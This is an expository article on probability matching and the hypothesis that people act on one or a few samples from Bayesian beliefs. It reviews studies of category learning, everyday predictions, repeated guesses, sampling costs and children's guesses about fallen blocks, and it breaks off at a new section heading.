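# Probability matching explained as sampling from Bayesian beliefs

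## Probability matching and the first signs of single samples, to 2008

In probability matching, people who repeatedly predict the same kind of event tend to choose each option about as often as it turns out to be correct. They would be right more often if they always chose the likelier option, a strategy psychologists call maximizing. Experimenters have reported matching since the 1950s, and it has puzzled them because maximizing is also the simpler strategy.

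One explanation, the sampling hypothesis, is that people's beliefs are better than their choices suggest. On this view, people form roughly the beliefs they would reach using Bayesian statistics, a standard mathematics of learning from evidence. But they act on one or a few possibilities that come to mind at random, instead of weighing all of them. Vul, Goodman and colleagues (2014) defended the hypothesis in *One and Done?*, arguing that considering so few possibilities can be the best policy when thinking takes time. Much of their evidence came from earlier studies with other aims, on how people sort objects into categories and how they guess quantities such as the length of a poem.

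### Matching and maximizing

Suppose a light is green on 70% of trials and red on the other 30%, in random order, and a participant guesses the colour before each trial. A participant who always guesses green is right 70% of the time. Under probability matching, the participant guesses green on 70% of trials and red on 30%. Because these guesses are unrelated to the order of the lights, the green guesses are right 70% of the time and the red guesses 30% of the time, so overall accuracy is 0.7² + 0.3² = 0.58, or 58%.

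In the classic experiments, nobody tells the participants the percentages. They learn the proportions from the outcomes of repeated trials, and their guesses settle near those proportions, often a little above 70% green when real money is at stake.

But slow learning can't fully explain probability matching. Rubinstein (2002) gave students a one-off problem with nothing to learn, in which they guessed the colours of five cards, each sealed in its own envelope, with a prize for every correct guess. Green was the best guess for every envelope. In two classes, of 50 and 74 students, only 42% and 38% guessed green five times. About 30% spread their guesses in rough proportion to the colours, as in two greens and one each of blue, yellow and brown. A spread this tidy looks more like a plan than like five random draws. *Probability matching in choice under uncertainty* describes a rival explanation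 that fits this pattern, called expectation matching, in which people work out how many of each outcome to expect and then set their guesses to match.

People can also stop matching. Shanks, Tunney and McCarthy (2002), in *A Re-Examination of Probability Matching and Rational Choice*, ran three experiments with a simple repeated choice, offering large payments, regular and meaningful feedback, and long training. In each experiment, large proportions of the participants ended up maximizing, and the payments, feedback and training all contributed. Shanks and his colleagues took this as support for rational choice theory. At the least, the results show that matching is not a fixed limit on what people can do, and any explanation of matching has to allow for people learning to maximize.

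### One draw from a posterior

Understanding the sampling hypothesis requires a little probability. Imagine two bags of marbles. One holds 70% green marbles and 30% red, and the other holds the reverse. Someone tosses a fair coin to pick a bag, pulls out a green marble and shows it to you. Which bag did it come from?

Bayes' rule gives the answer. Start with the probability of each hypothesis before seeing the evidence (the prior), and multiply it by the probability of the evidence if that hypothesis were true (the likelihood):

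P(hypothesis | evidence) ∝ P(hypothesis) × P(evidence | hypothesis)

For the mostly green bag the product is 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.35, and for the mostly red bag it is 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15. Dividing each by their sum, 0.5, gives 0.7 and 0.3. These two numbers are the posterior, the probabilities a Bayesian reasoner gives to the hypotheses after seeing the evidence.

A reasoner who wants to be right as often as possible names the mostly green bag whenever the marble is green. Suppose another person has the same beliefs but names whichever bag comes to mind, and each bag comes to mind at random with a chance equal to its posterior probability. The bag that comes to mind is a sample from the person's beliefs. When the marble is green, the mostly green bag has a posterior probability of 70%, so over many such rounds this person names it 70% of the time and is right 58% of the time. Acting on one sample is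 enough to produce matching. A person who draws several samples and goes with the majority will name the likelier bag more often, which is how Vul and colleagues explain the results of Shanks and his co-authors.

Matching doesn't imply sampling, because people may match for other reasons. The example with the bags also shows that "matching" can mean two things. The coin picks each bag half the time, so a person who matched past frequencies would name each bag on half of the rounds, whatever colour the marble was. A person who did posterior matching would give each answer with a frequency equal to its posterior probability, naming the mostly green bag 70% of the time after a green marble and 30% of the time after a red one. In the experiment with the lights, participants have only the past record to go on, so someone who copies the proportions of past outcomes looks the same as someone who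 samples from Bayesian beliefs. To tell them apart, researchers needed tasks in which the posterior differs from any frequency that the participants had seen.

### Sorting objects by rule

Category learning is such a task. In *A Rational Analysis of Rule-based Concept Learning*, Goodman, Tenenbaum and colleagues (2008) built a Bayesian model of it and tested the model on older data from an experiment that Medin and Schaffer designed in 1978 and Nosofsky, Palmeri and McKinley repeated in 1994. There were sixteen possible objects, each with four features that could be 0 or 1. Participants learned to sort nine of them, five into category A and four into category B, and then sorted the remaining seven as well.

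The model's hypotheses are all the rules that one can write by joining statements about features with "and" and "or". Longer rules have lower priors. "The first feature is 0" has a prior probability of about 1.7 in a thousand, while "the first and third features are 0, or the second and fourth are 0" has a prior of about 6 in a hundred million. However, the long rule sorts all nine training objects correctly, and the short one gets two wrong. Each error multiplies a rule's likelihood by a fixed penalty, so the posterior balances simplicity against accuracy. With the penalty that Goodman and colleagues used for the group data, the rules "the first feature is 0" and "the third feature is 0" each received 23% of the posterior, and many other rules with small shares made up most of the rest.

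To predict how people would sort an object, the model averages the predictions of all the rules, weighting each by its posterior probability. Across the sixteen objects, these averages accounted for 98% of the variance in the proportion of participants who answered "A". The group's answers alone could suggest that each participant had weighed all the rules.

The individual answers look different. The two leading rules use the first feature and the third. For the seven new objects, in order, a person using the first feature answers AAABBBB, and a person using the third answers BBAABAB. They agree on only three objects. If half of a crowd used each rule, the crowd would split evenly on the other four, even though everyone in it was sure of their answers.

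Goodman and colleagues could therefore compare two accounts that predict the same group averages. In the first, each participant answers each question independently, with a probability averaged over all rules. In the second, which they called hypothesis sampling, each participant finishes training with one or a few rules drawn from the posterior and applies them to every object. A model that treats the seven answers as independent, with probabilities set to the group's percentages, reproduces those percentages perfectly, but it explained only 24% of the variance in how often the different patterns of seven answers occurred. The Bayesian model, with one sampled rule per person and a 9% chance of error on each answer, explained 85% across the 36 patterns that Nosofsky and his co-authors had reported.

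That is good evidence that people apply a rule throughout, but weaker evidence that the posterior determines which rule they end up with. RULEX, an earlier non-Bayesian model from Nosofsky's group that builds rules by simple heuristics, explained 86% of the same variance. It needed several more adjustable parameters, which counts against it, but the patterns alone don't show which model is right.

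Goodman and colleagues also ran their own experiment, with 47 students and drawings of amoeba-like creatures that varied in seven features. For each new "species", a student saw three to six members and two non-members for 15 to 30 seconds, and then judged all 128 possible creatures without feedback. Most students seemed to rely on rules about one or two features. In one run, a rule about the first feature fitted all five training examples, but the student's answers agreed with it only half the time. They agreed 97% of the time with a rule about the fifth feature, which got one of the examples wrong. A maximizer would have chosen the first-feature rule, while someone who draws a single rule at random will sometimes get one that is only plausible. A student who didn't look carefully at the examples could also end up with the worse rule.

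### Cakes, poems and pharaohs

Participants in the category experiments learned everything in the laboratory, but Griffiths and Tenenbaum (2006), in *Optimal Predictions in Everyday Cognition*, asked about things that people already knew. For example, they asked how long a cake would bake in total if it had been in the oven for 35 minutes, and how many lines a poem had if a friend quoted line 5. Two groups of undergraduates, one of 208 and one of 142, filled in a short survey in which each student made one prediction about each of five topics. Every topic came in five versions (the cake had been in the oven for 10, 20, 35, 50 or 70 minutes, for instance), and each student saw only one version of each topic.

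The Bayesian answer depends on how the quantity varies in the world. For a man's life span, the prior is roughly a bell curve with a mean of 75 years and a standard deviation of 16. For the likelihood, Griffiths and Tenenbaum assumed that one is equally likely to meet the man at any point in his life. The chance of meeting him at his present age is then 1 divided by his total life span, and it is zero for any total below his present age. Multiplying the prior by the likelihood gives a posterior over total life spans. The prediction is the median of this posterior, the total that he is equally likely to exceed or fall short of. It is about 75 years for a man of 18, 39 or 51, and several years more for a man of 75.

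Other quantities require different prediction rules. Film earnings follow a power law, with many modest films and a few enormous hits, so the best prediction is a multiple of the earnings so far. A film that has earned $40 million should finish at around $60 million, and one that has earned $6 million at around $9 million. For the reigns of pharaohs, the best prediction adds a constant number of years to the reign so far.

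The students' median answers followed these differently shaped curves. Griffiths and Tenenbaum could not distinguish the medians from the Bayesian predictions for life spans, film run times, film earnings, poem lengths and the terms of US representatives, and the medians for cakes came close. They had to drop a question about marriages because 52% of the students answered that marriages last forever. For pharaohs' reigns, the medians had the right shape but were too high. When Griffiths and Tenenbaum asked another 35 students how long a typical pharaoh reigned, the median answer was 30 years, well above the true figure. With that belief built in, the model added about 12 years to the reign so far instead of about 6, and it fitted the students' answers closely. This result shows less than the other fits because it uses students' beliefs to explain students' predictions, while the other priors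 came from public records without tuning.

These results concern medians, but the sign of sampling is in the spread of answers around them. In 2014, Vul and colleagues compared that spread with the posterior, quantile by quantile. For example, they compared the answer that a tenth of the participants fell below with the value that a tenth of the posterior lies below. The match was nearly perfect over seven of the topics combined. For life spans, the students' answers were more tightly bunched than the posterior.

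We would expect the scatter in the students' answers to follow the posterior if each student wrote down one plausible total, but not if they all worked out the best answer and wrote it down a little carelessly. The match is close partly because of averaging, since the plots pool five versions of each question and the plot with the closest match also pools the topics.

### Two remembered instances

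Mozer, Pashler and Homaei (2008) reused the title of Griffiths and Tenenbaum's paper, *Optimal Predictions in Everyday Cognition*, and added a question about whether the wisdom was that of individuals or of crowds. In 1906 Francis Galton had found that visitors to a livestock show guessed the weight of an ox at 1,197 pounds on average, when it weighed 1,198. The average could be this accurate without any one visitor needing to know much about oxen. Mozer and his colleagues suspected that the students' medians were also accurate because they combined many people's guesses, even if each student knew little.

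To test this, Mozer and colleagues simulated participants who each remember only a small number, k, of real instances, such as two poems, one of 5 lines and one of 12. Asked to guess the length of a poem from which a friend has quoted line 7, the participant discards the 5-line poem as too short and answers with the smallest remaining total, 12. If no remembered instance is long enough, the participant adds a fixed percentage to the number in the question. With k = 2 and a fixed percentage of 30%, the medians of the simulated crowds were closer to the students' medians than the Bayesian predictions were on six of the eight topics. By the available estimate, the simulated results also varied no more from one run of the experiment to the next than the human results did. This check was indirect because the researchers did not have the spread of individual answers.

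The model initially did poorly on life spans. When asked about a man of 96, most simulated participants remembered nobody old enough, so they added 30% to his age and predicted that he would live to nearly 125. Cutting the percentage to 3% for this topic fixed the fit. The justification was that people know hardly anyone lives so long, but that knowledge goes beyond two examples, so the change restores some of what the model was meant to do without.

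Mozer and colleagues anticipated the objection that the two-instance model could be called a rough way of carrying out Bayesian inference, and they granted part of it. Answering with the smallest suitable instance does resemble the Bayesian preference for totals not far above the number in the question. They wrote that if the data had called for 20 instances per person, they would not have thought the sampling account very different from the Bayesian one, but that with two, the accounts "have to be viewed as qualitatively distinct". They also complained that Bayesian language is broad enough to redescribe almost any heuristic, which can hide how limited people's reasoning is.

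Their argument does not distinguish between how much a person knows and how much of it the person uses for one answer. A person might have only ever noticed two poems, or might have a good sense of how long poems run but answer quickly from the one or two examples that come to mind. In either case, individual answers would be scattered, and the median of a crowd's answers would be sensible.

In *The Wisdom of Individuals*, Lewandowsky, Griffiths and Kalish (2009) tested how much people know about everyday quantities. They used iterated learning, in which a person's answer on one trial generates the question on the next. If the person answers by sampling from a posterior, a long enough chain of trials should produce each value about as often as the person thinks it likely. A person who remembers only two instances should produce a much narrower range of values. The results were inconsistent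 with this two-instance model, and the researchers concluded that individuals have fairly sophisticated knowledge of everyday quantities. This is better evidence against the claim that people know little than against the claim that they use very little of what they know, which defenders of sampling readily accept.

### From the crowd to the person

All these studies have trouble distinguishing sampling from fixed differences in belief between people. In the bag example, suppose 100 people each see one green marble and 70 of them name the mostly green bag. Each person may have drawn a sample, and might have answered differently a minute later. Or 70 people may have been firmly convinced of one answer and 30 of the other, and would have kept giving the same answer. One answer per person can't separate these cases, and the students who predicted baking times answered the cake question only once.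 In the category experiment each person answered seven questions, so Goodman and colleagues could tell a steady rule from separate guesses, but someone with a fixed belief would also follow a steady rule.

Asking someone the same question twice and averaging the answers reduces error. The second answer helps as much as a stranger's would if both answers are independent draws from a distribution that everyone shares, and it adds nothing if the person has one fixed belief. For cases in between, let r be the correlation between the errors of the two answers. The average then has (1 + r)/2 of the error variance of a single answer, which is half when r is 0 and all of it when r is 1.

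Vul and Pashler (2008), in *Measuring the Crowd Within*, asked people the same general-knowledge questions twice. As Steegen et al. (2014) recount in a registered replication study, the experiment showed that a wisdom-of-crowds effect can arise within one person, because averaging a person's guesses brings them closer to the truth. The second guess therefore added information, so people were not just reporting a single stored number. Averaging two guesses from one person helped much less, however, than averaging guesses from two people. Vul and colleagues at one point describe the errors of such repeated guesses as independent, but the smaller benefit means that they were only partly independent.

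In *One and Done?*, Vul and colleagues asked people for several estimates of the price of the same kind of product, such as a diamond ring or a snowboard, and compared the spread of the answers with the spread of real prices online. People's average guesses varied about as much as real prices do, but each person's own guesses varied much less. If people had drawn independent samples from the same distribution, the reverse would be true, with each person's guesses varying widely and their averages differing little.

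Vul and colleagues conceded that these data alone don't show why. People may draw a price once and reuse it, or stay near it, for their later guesses. Or each person may have a narrow and somewhat wrong idea of what diamond rings cost. Each person's guesses spread more widely for products whose real prices vary more, which is weak evidence against the most extreme version of the second explanation, in which each person knows only a single price. But a narrow, biased sense of the range would also produce that pattern.

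Vul and colleagues cited the effects of time and memory as evidence that people reuse samples. In Vul and Pashler's experiment, the correlation between a person's two guesses fell as the delay between them grew. This should happen if people forget their first guess and draw a new sample, whereas a stable bias should persist through the delay. Hourihan and Benjamin found in 2010 that, even without a delay, two guesses were less alike in people with lower working-memory capacity, who would have more trouble remembering an earlier answer. When Vul, Hanus and Kanwisher used a visual task in 2009 that kept people from reusing a sample, successive guesses looked independent.

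These results make reuse the more likely reason for much of the agreement between a person's guesses, though beliefs can also drift over a delay, and some of the agreement may come from real differences in what people know. A second guess that differs from the first shows that a person has more than one answer available, but two guesses per question can't show whether each answer comes up as often as it should under that person's own posterior.

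## The 2014 argument that one sample can be enough

Even if people do answer with a random draw from their beliefs, it isn't obvious that they should. Eberhardt and Danks (2011), in *Confirmation in the Cognitive Sciences*, argued that matching is odd evidence for Bayesian reasoning. Researchers value Bayesian models because they describe rational reasoning, but a rational person picks the most probable hypothesis. If three hypotheses have posterior probabilities of 30%, 30% and 40%, everyone with the same information should name the third. Yet psychologists counted a model as confirmed when about 30% of participants named the first, 30% the second and 40% the third.

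Eberhardt and Danks took their main example from a 2007 experiment by Schulz, Bonawitz and Griffiths. Four- and five-year-olds heard a story in which an animal had the same symptom day after day. Each day had two possible causes, a physical one that kept changing and a feeling of fear that recurred every day. Schulz and her co-authors then compared the share of children who chose each cause with its posterior probability in their model. By that measure, the group looks like one good Bayesian, even though many children chose the less likely cause.

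Eberhardt and Danks listed four claims that can't all be true: people are Bayesian learners, they choose the best option given their beliefs, experiments give everyone the same priors and incentives, and the distribution of answers matches the posterior. A defender who drops the second claim has to find conditions under which answering with a random draw from the posterior is rational, and show that the experiments meet them.

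They considered competition as a possible explanation for probability matching. Suppose food is at site X with probability 0.75 and at site Y with probability 0.25, and two foragers get nothing if they pick the same site. If one forager goes to X 75% of the time, the other has a 0.75 × 0.25 chance of finding uncontested food at X and a 0.25 × 0.75 chance at Y. These chances are equal, so neither forager gains by abandoning matching. But people in a reasoning experiment aren't competing for the truth, since one person knowing it doesn't stop others from knowing it too.

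Vul and colleagues proposed a different circumstance, a shortage of time. Their paper offers the kind of argument that Eberhardt and Danks had asked for, although they don't cite the pair and only thank them for discussions. The critics they name are Mozer and his co-authors, who proposed the two-instance model.

Sampling also answers the paper's puzzle of why people would manage a difficult Bayesian calculation and then fail at the easy step of picking the largest probability. Someone who samples never has the full list of probabilities to pick from. Six variables can form over three million causal structures, and ten objects can form over 100,000 groupings, so computer scientists often draw samples from a posterior over so many possibilities instead of calculating all of it.

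### Choosing between two options

Suppose one of two options is correct, and the likelier one has posterior probability p. An agent draws k samples and takes the majority answer. If q is the chance that the majority favours the likelier option, then

accuracy = qp + (1 − q)(1 − p)

With one sample, q equals p, which is posterior matching. A second sample doesn't change q, because it either agrees with the first or produces a tie that is broken by a coin toss. When p is 0.7, three samples raise the share of choices that go to the likelier option from 70% to 78.4%, and five raise it to 83.7%. Accuracy rises more slowly, from 58% with one sample to 61.4% with three and 63.5% with five. A maximizer's accuracy is 70%.

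Acting on one sample lowers accuracy by (2p − 1)(1 − p) compared with maximizing. The loss is largest at p = 0.75, where it is 12.5 percentage points. It is zero when the options are equally likely, because more samples can't improve the choice, and when one option is certain, because the first sample is always right. Vul and colleagues contrasted this with Jacob Bernoulli's calculation that "moral certainty" about a probability takes more than 25,000 observations. Estimating p precisely is much harder than finding out whether it is above or below one half.

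The agent doesn't know p in advance, so Vul and colleagues averaged over all values from 0.5 to 1, treating them as equally likely. This average has a simple formula, which doesn't appear in their paper. Laplace's rule of succession says that if m out of k draws came out one way, and every underlying probability was equally likely beforehand, the next draw will come out the same way with probability (m + 1)/(k + 2). Here the correct answer plays the part of the next draw. For odd k, the majority is equally likely to be any whole number from (k + 1)/2 to k, and the average of those is (3k + 1)/4. Putting that in place of m gives

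average accuracy = (3k + 5) / (4(k + 2))

The chance of a correct choice is 2/3 with one sample, 7/10 with three and 5/7 with five, and it approaches the maximizer's 3/4 as the number of samples grows. Random guessing is right half the time, so the first sample provides two thirds of the maximizer's improvement over guessing.

### The price of another sample

In the model, the only drawback of drawing another sample is the time it takes. Vul and colleagues expressed this with the action/sample ratio, c, which is the time it takes to act and reach the next decision divided by the time it takes to draw one sample. If c is 10, drawing ten samples doubles the time a decision takes compared with drawing none.

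If an action and a sample each take one second, so that c equals 1, guessing at random is a better policy than drawing one sample per decision. Suppose each correct answer pays a dollar. In 100 seconds, an agent who guesses makes 100 decisions and earns about $50. An agent who draws one sample each time makes only 50 decisions, and would have to get every one right to earn $50.

More generally, if an action takes one unit of time, a decision takes 1 + k/c units. Dividing the average payoff by the decision time gives the reward per unit of time. The last two columns of the table show the result when c is 10.

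| Samples | Chooses likelier option, p = 0.7 | Accuracy, p = 0.7 | Accuracy averaged over p | Reward rate, errors free | Reward rate, errors cost what successes earn |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 50% | 0.50 | 0 |
| 1 | 70% | 58% | 66.7% | 0.61 | 0.303 |
| 3 | 78.4% | 61.4% | 70% | 0.54 | 0.308 |
| 5 | 83.7% | 63.5% | 71.4% | 0.48 | 0.286 |

According to the formula, if errors carry no penalty, one sample is best when c is between 3 and 39. Below 3 the agent should guess, and above 39 it should draw three or more samples. If an error loses as much as a success earns, guessing earns nothing on average, and one sample is best when c is below 9. Vul and colleagues gave similar thresholds, writing that c must be "2 or greater" for sampling to be worthwhile when errors carry no penalty, and that one sample is best below about 10 when they carry the equal penalty. Near that second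 threshold, the choice between one and three samples hardly matters, since at c = 10 three samples earn less than 2% more than one.

Vul and colleagues acknowledged that the number of samples matters more if the agent often faces moderately difficult decisions. If p were always 0.7 and an error lost as much as a correct decision gained, one sample would be best only for c below about 3.8. At c = 10, five samples would earn about 24% more than one.

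### Stopping early, many options and quantities

Drawing a fixed number of samples is wasteful because, if the first three of five agree, the last two can't change the decision. Vul and colleagues therefore tried two rules that can stop early. One stops when either option leads by T samples (the sequential probability ratio test), and the other when either option has T samples in total. Both rules earned slightly more than the fixed rule when sampling was quick, but they used about the same number of samples on average. When errors carried no penalty, the best version of each rule averaged no more than one sample for any c below 25.

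Vul and colleagues also simulated choices among 4, 8, 16 and 32 options. One sample remained best over a wide range of costs. At lower costs per sample, the best number rose more steeply as options were added, reaching 75 at the extreme. At a given cost, it grew roughly with the logarithm of the number of options. This reproduces Hick's law, the long-established finding that people's response times grow with that logarithm. Earlier explanations of the law assumed that people stay equally accurate as options are added. In this model accuracy falls, as it does in people who can set their own pace.

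For quantities, such as how far to throw a ball of paper, the 2014 argument assumes a reward that shrinks with distance from the right answer. Careful aim is pointless if the bin is an inch below your hand or at the foot of a skyscraper when you are at the top. Taking many samples is worthwhile only when the difficulty is in between, as with a bin across the room, and samples are quick to draw. With c at 10 or less, one sample was best at every level of difficulty.

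### Do people think more when more is at stake?

Vul and colleagues predicted that people would draw more samples when the stakes were higher, and they tested this on 25 probability-matching studies from Vulkan's 2000 review. They defined the stakes in each study as how much more a maximizer would expect to earn per choice than a matcher.

To infer the number of samples, they used the Luce exponent, L, a measure of how far choices lean toward the likelier option:

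odds of choosing the likelier option = (odds that it is correct)^L

If a light is green 70% of the time, the odds of green are 7 to 3. Someone who matches guesses green 70% of the time and has an exponent of 1. Someone who guesses green about 84.5% of the time has an exponent of 2, because the odds of that choice are 49 to 9, which are 7² to 3². An agent who samples until one option leads by T samples has an exponent of exactly T, so you can calculate the expected number of samples from the exponent and p.

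The stakes and the inferred number of samples correlated at .61 on logarithmic scales (95% confidence interval .28 to .81). People were closer to maximizing in the studies where it paid better, which matches what Shanks and his co-authors had found within their own experiments.

Some of this correlation may arise because both quantities are computed from p. If people chose the likelier option 80% of the time in every study, whatever its probability, the inferred number of samples would fall as p rose, because the same choices would look closer to matching. The stakes also fall as p rises above 0.75, so studies in that range would show a positive correlation even though nobody was adjusting to the stakes. Below 0.75 the stakes rise with p, so the bias would be towards a negative correlation. Reward sizes also differed between studies and affect only the stakes, so the correlation needn't be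 an artefact. A fairer test would hold p fixed and vary the payment.

The prediction also doesn't follow directly from the model. Doubling every payment in an experiment doubles the reward rate for both one sample and five samples, so the best number of samples stays the same. Adding a penalty for errors does change the best number. For larger prizes alone to justify more thought, thinking must have some downside that doesn't grow with the prizes, such as effort or time that participants would like to spend elsewhere. Vul and colleagues mentioned effort as a likely extra downside but left it out of their calculations. The correlation is therefore a better fit for the general idea that people think harder when it matters than for a model in which the only downside of thinking is the time it takes.

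### What the argument assumes

The samples in the model are exact and independent, each a fresh draw from the true posterior. Most practical sampling methods don't work like that. They move step by step from one hypothesis to a neighbouring one, so successive samples resemble each other, and they may need many steps before the starting point stops mattering. Vul and colleagues treated all those steps as the cost of one exact sample, and accepted that producing one is probably slow. (Later models let people act on the linked samples themselves.)

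This casts doubt on the assumed value of c. Vul and colleagues suggested a value near 10 because most experimental trials last a few seconds and considering a hypothesis might take a few hundred milliseconds, but they called this "speculation". If an exact sample took two seconds in a four-second trial, c would be 2, and if errors carried no penalty, guessing at random would be the best strategy under the model.

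We can now estimate c for one kind of judgment. In *Think again?*, Hamrick, Smith and colleagues (2015) asked people whether a moving ball would go through a hole, and fitted the response times with a model in which people imagine the ball's path several times. Each imagined path took about 46 milliseconds, plus 64 milliseconds for each bounce. The rest of a trial took about 3 seconds, made up of 2.3 seconds of animation and 0.7 seconds for preparing and responding. Dividing this time by the time per path gives a c of roughly 64 for a path with no bounces and 17 for one with two. These figures depend on the model being right, but they suggest that samples can take less time, relative to the rest of a trial, than Vul and colleagues guessed. In the best-fitting version of the model, people stopped when one answer was ahead by two samples, so they never stopped after one.

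The argument also requires that people can use the time they save to make more decisions. If a session has a fixed number of trials, a participant who answers quickly earns less and goes home early. Leaving early may be worth something to the participant, but it isn't the benefit in the model. The students who predicted cake times and poem lengths each had five questions to answer, however fast they were. One could reply that people bring to the laboratory a habit that works well in ordinary life, where there is usually another decision to make. Eberhardt and Danks had considered this kind of reply and found it incomplete without an account of which everyday task the habit suits and why people would apply it to a different one.

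When experimenters reward speed, people tend to decide too slowly. Evans, Bennett and Brown (2018), in *Optimal or not; depends on the task*, noted that most studies of rapid perceptual decisions had found people too cautious to earn the most per minute. Those studies had left little time between decisions, which makes fast decisions more rewarding. Evans and his colleagues lengthened the delay, especially after errors, and asked 80 students to judge which way a cloud of dots was moving. With practice the students came close to the best policy on average, with as many too hasty as too cautious. The evidence came from the screen, so the result doesn't directly concern samples from a person's beliefs. But it gives no reason to think that people naturally decide fast enough to earn the most per minute.

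### Rare disasters

Choosing between a right answer and a wrong one is an easy test of deciding from one sample, because overlooking an unlikely possibility does little harm. Vul and colleagues gave Russian roulette as the opposite case. Five of the six chambers are empty, so an agent who imagines one outcome will usually imagine surviving and pull the trigger. Lieder, Griffiths and Hsu, in *Over-representation of extreme events in decision-making reflects rational use of cognitive resources*, calculated that an agent would need 51 samples to refuse the game 99.99% of the time. Someone would need almost 700,000 samples to have even a 50% chance of noticing a one-in-a-million disaster.

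Vul and colleagues suggested that people might sample high-stakes possibilities more often than their probability warrants, and Lieder and colleagues developed this idea into a detailed model. In the model, the chance that an outcome comes to mind is proportional to its probability multiplied by the size of the gain or loss. In Russian roulette, death therefore comes to mind almost every time, so a single sample is enough for someone to refuse to play. When people combine several samples, they give extreme outcomes less weight in the average, which partly corrects for oversampling them. The estimate is still biased toward the extremes, but it varies much less from one occasion to the next, and this benefit outweighs the bias when there are few samples.

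The model predicts that people will overestimate how often extreme events happen. Lieder and colleagues asked 100 people online how many American adults had experienced various events in 2015, and kept the answers of the 78 who passed the attention checks. Across 37 events, from headaches to murder, people tended to overestimate an event's frequency more when they judged the event more extreme (rank correlation .46). But extreme events such as murder are also rare, and people may overestimate rare events for other reasons. Lieder and colleagues also cited earlier experiments in which extreme and moderate outcomes were equally frequent and people still remembered the extreme ones more often.

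The best amount of oversampling depends on how many samples a person has time to draw, which they may not know. *Over-representation of Extreme Events in Decision-Making* (2018) makes the oversampling depend on the number of samples the person expects to draw. In simulations, the model still produced the familiar pattern of risky and cautious choices when that expectation was too high by a factor of 100 million.

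The remedy changes the sampling hypothesis only where outcomes differ in importance. If a right answer and a wrong one matter equally, the formula reduces to ordinary sampling from the posterior, which produces posterior matching. Where the stakes are uneven, people should no longer match the posterior, so matching isn't a general sign of sampling.

### How much of the objection remains

Vul and colleagues supplied the first of the two things that Eberhardt and Danks asked for. They showed that a sensible agent would act on one sample when samples take a moderate amount of time, errors do little harm and more decisions are waiting. They did not show that these conditions held in the experiments that had suggested sampling, where nobody had measured c and the number of questions was usually fixed.

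The argument also assumes that people think by sampling. If someone could identify the most likely answer as quickly as they could draw one sample, maximizing would be better at every value of c. Sampling is a reasonable assumption for a choice among thousands of category rules. It is less reasonable for predicting a light that is green 70% of the time, because always guessing green takes no more thought than matching. In *Sampling as a resource-rational constraint*, Sanborn, Zhu and colleagues (2020) find sampling an especially compelling assumption, but they accept the general point that calculating the best use of limited resources can't settle what the limits are.

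Another way to meet the objection is to make a weaker claim. Griffiths and colleagues (2012) described Bayesian models as a way to generate hypotheses to test, and denied that using them means asserting that people are optimal. This removes the contradiction, but it also gives up the explanation that people answer as they do because doing so is rational. Eberhardt and Danks thought that explanation was what made the models worth having.

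It is still unclear when to expect matching. Marcus and Davis (2013), in *How Robust Are Probabilistic Models of Higher-Level Cognition?*, complained that a model's fit can depend on which choice rule the researchers assume. In a later reply, *Still searching for principles*, they listed Bayesian studies that used maximizing, matching or the median of the posterior, and found no general principle for choosing among them. Vul and colleagues limited their claim to choices and guesses about what is true. When people rate how similar two things are, or how likely one thing is to cause another, they seem to use many more samples or the whole posterior, and the 2014 paper leaves the reason open.

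A theory of sampling costs could in principle supply the missing rule, because c and the penalty for errors together imply a number of samples, which in turn implies how often people should choose the likelier option. To test the theory, researchers would have to measure c separately, before looking at the choices. In the reanalysis of the 25 studies, Vul and colleagues inferred the number of samples from the choices.

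## Tests with children and in perception, 2010 to 2015

Between 2010 and 2015, three groups of researchers tested posterior matching more directly than earlier studies had. One worked mainly with preschool children, who have no training in statistics. The other two studied sight and hearing, where an established theory explains why people answer the same question differently at different times.

### Guessing the fallen block

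Four- and five-year-olds often give different answers to the same question. In *Rational variability in children's causal inferences*, Denison, Bonawitz and colleagues (2012) proposed that some of this variation comes from sampling. A common explanation had been that children try to pick the best answer but sometimes slip because their attention or memory fails.

In their first experiment, 40 children learned that red and blue blocks made a toy light up and play music. Each child helped count 20 red blocks and 5 blue ones, which the experimenter poured into an opaque bag. She then knocked the bag over as if by accident, secretly switched the toy on, and asked which colour of block had fallen in. If the children maximized, all would say red, and if they matched, 80% would. On the first guess, 28 of the 40 (70%) said red, which is reliably above half and not reliably different from 80%.

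Half of the children did this three times in a row, and the other half did it once a week for three weeks. If guesses were independent draws, children would change colour from one guess to the next 32% of the time. The children who waited a week changed 11 times out of 40. Those who made all their guesses in one session changed 35 times out of 40, and 16 of these 20 children alternated (for example, red, blue, red).

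Denison and her colleagues compared this with Vul and Pashler's experiment, in which adults' guesses also depended on each other less after a delay. But the adults' second guesses resembled their first, as they should if people reuse a sample, while the children in a single session avoided their last answer. The researchers mention a better explanation, that children take a repeated question from an adult as a hint that they were wrong. The weekly guesses weren't fully independent either. Of the 12 guesses that followed a blue guess, 8 were blue, compared with 7 of the 28 that followed a red guess.

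Two more experiments varied the mix of colours, and each child guessed once. The table includes the first guesses from the first experiment.

| Blocks in the bag | Share of the commonest colour | Children | Guessed the commonest colour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 and 1 | 95% | 25 | 84% |
| 20 and 5 | 80% | 40 | 70% |
| 15 and 5 | 75% | 25 | 60% |
| 18, 2 and 2 | 82% | 50 | 72% |
| 14, 4 and 4 | 64% | 50 | 48% |

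The guesses rise and fall with the mix but are below the true share in every row, perhaps because some children guessed at random. Each child guessed only once, so none could have produced the match by planning a spread of guesses, as Rubinstein's students seem to have done.

The main rival explanation was that children maximize, except for a fixed fraction who guess at random. Children overall would then choose the most common colour equally often, whatever its share of the bag. For the two-colour bags, this model fitted best with 58% of children guessing at random, which predicts that children choose the more common colour 71% of the time for every bag. Matching combined with 30% random guessing fitted slightly better, making the results less than four times as probable. The three-colour bags gave stronger evidence for matching, which made the results about 80 times as probable when both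 models kept the rates of random guessing from the two-colour bags.

A child who misremembers the counts and then picks whichever colour seems most common would also make more mistakes when the counts are closer. Denison and colleagues conceded that such a model might fit, but thought it unlikely because the children had recited the counts less than a minute earlier.

In the fourth experiment, the more likely colour was the rarer one. The experimenter put 14 red and 6 blue blocks in one bag and 2 blue blocks in another, shuffled the bags, chose one with a counting rhyme and knocked it over. The probability that a blue block would fall out was 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 1 = 65%, although only 36% of all the blocks were blue. Children said blue on 26 of 38 trials (68%). When the experimenter poured all the blocks into a single bag, other children said red on 24 of 36 trials (67%), close to the 64% of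 blocks that were red.

This is good evidence that the children weren't just copying the proportions they had counted. It is weaker evidence against imperfect maximizing, because maximizers with the earlier rate of random guessing would pick the likelier colour 71% of the time in both versions. The children couldn't explain what they were doing. One explanation cited "the color of hot lava", and only 6% of explanations across the four experiments mentioned how many blocks there were of each colour.

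### Keeping a guess until it fails

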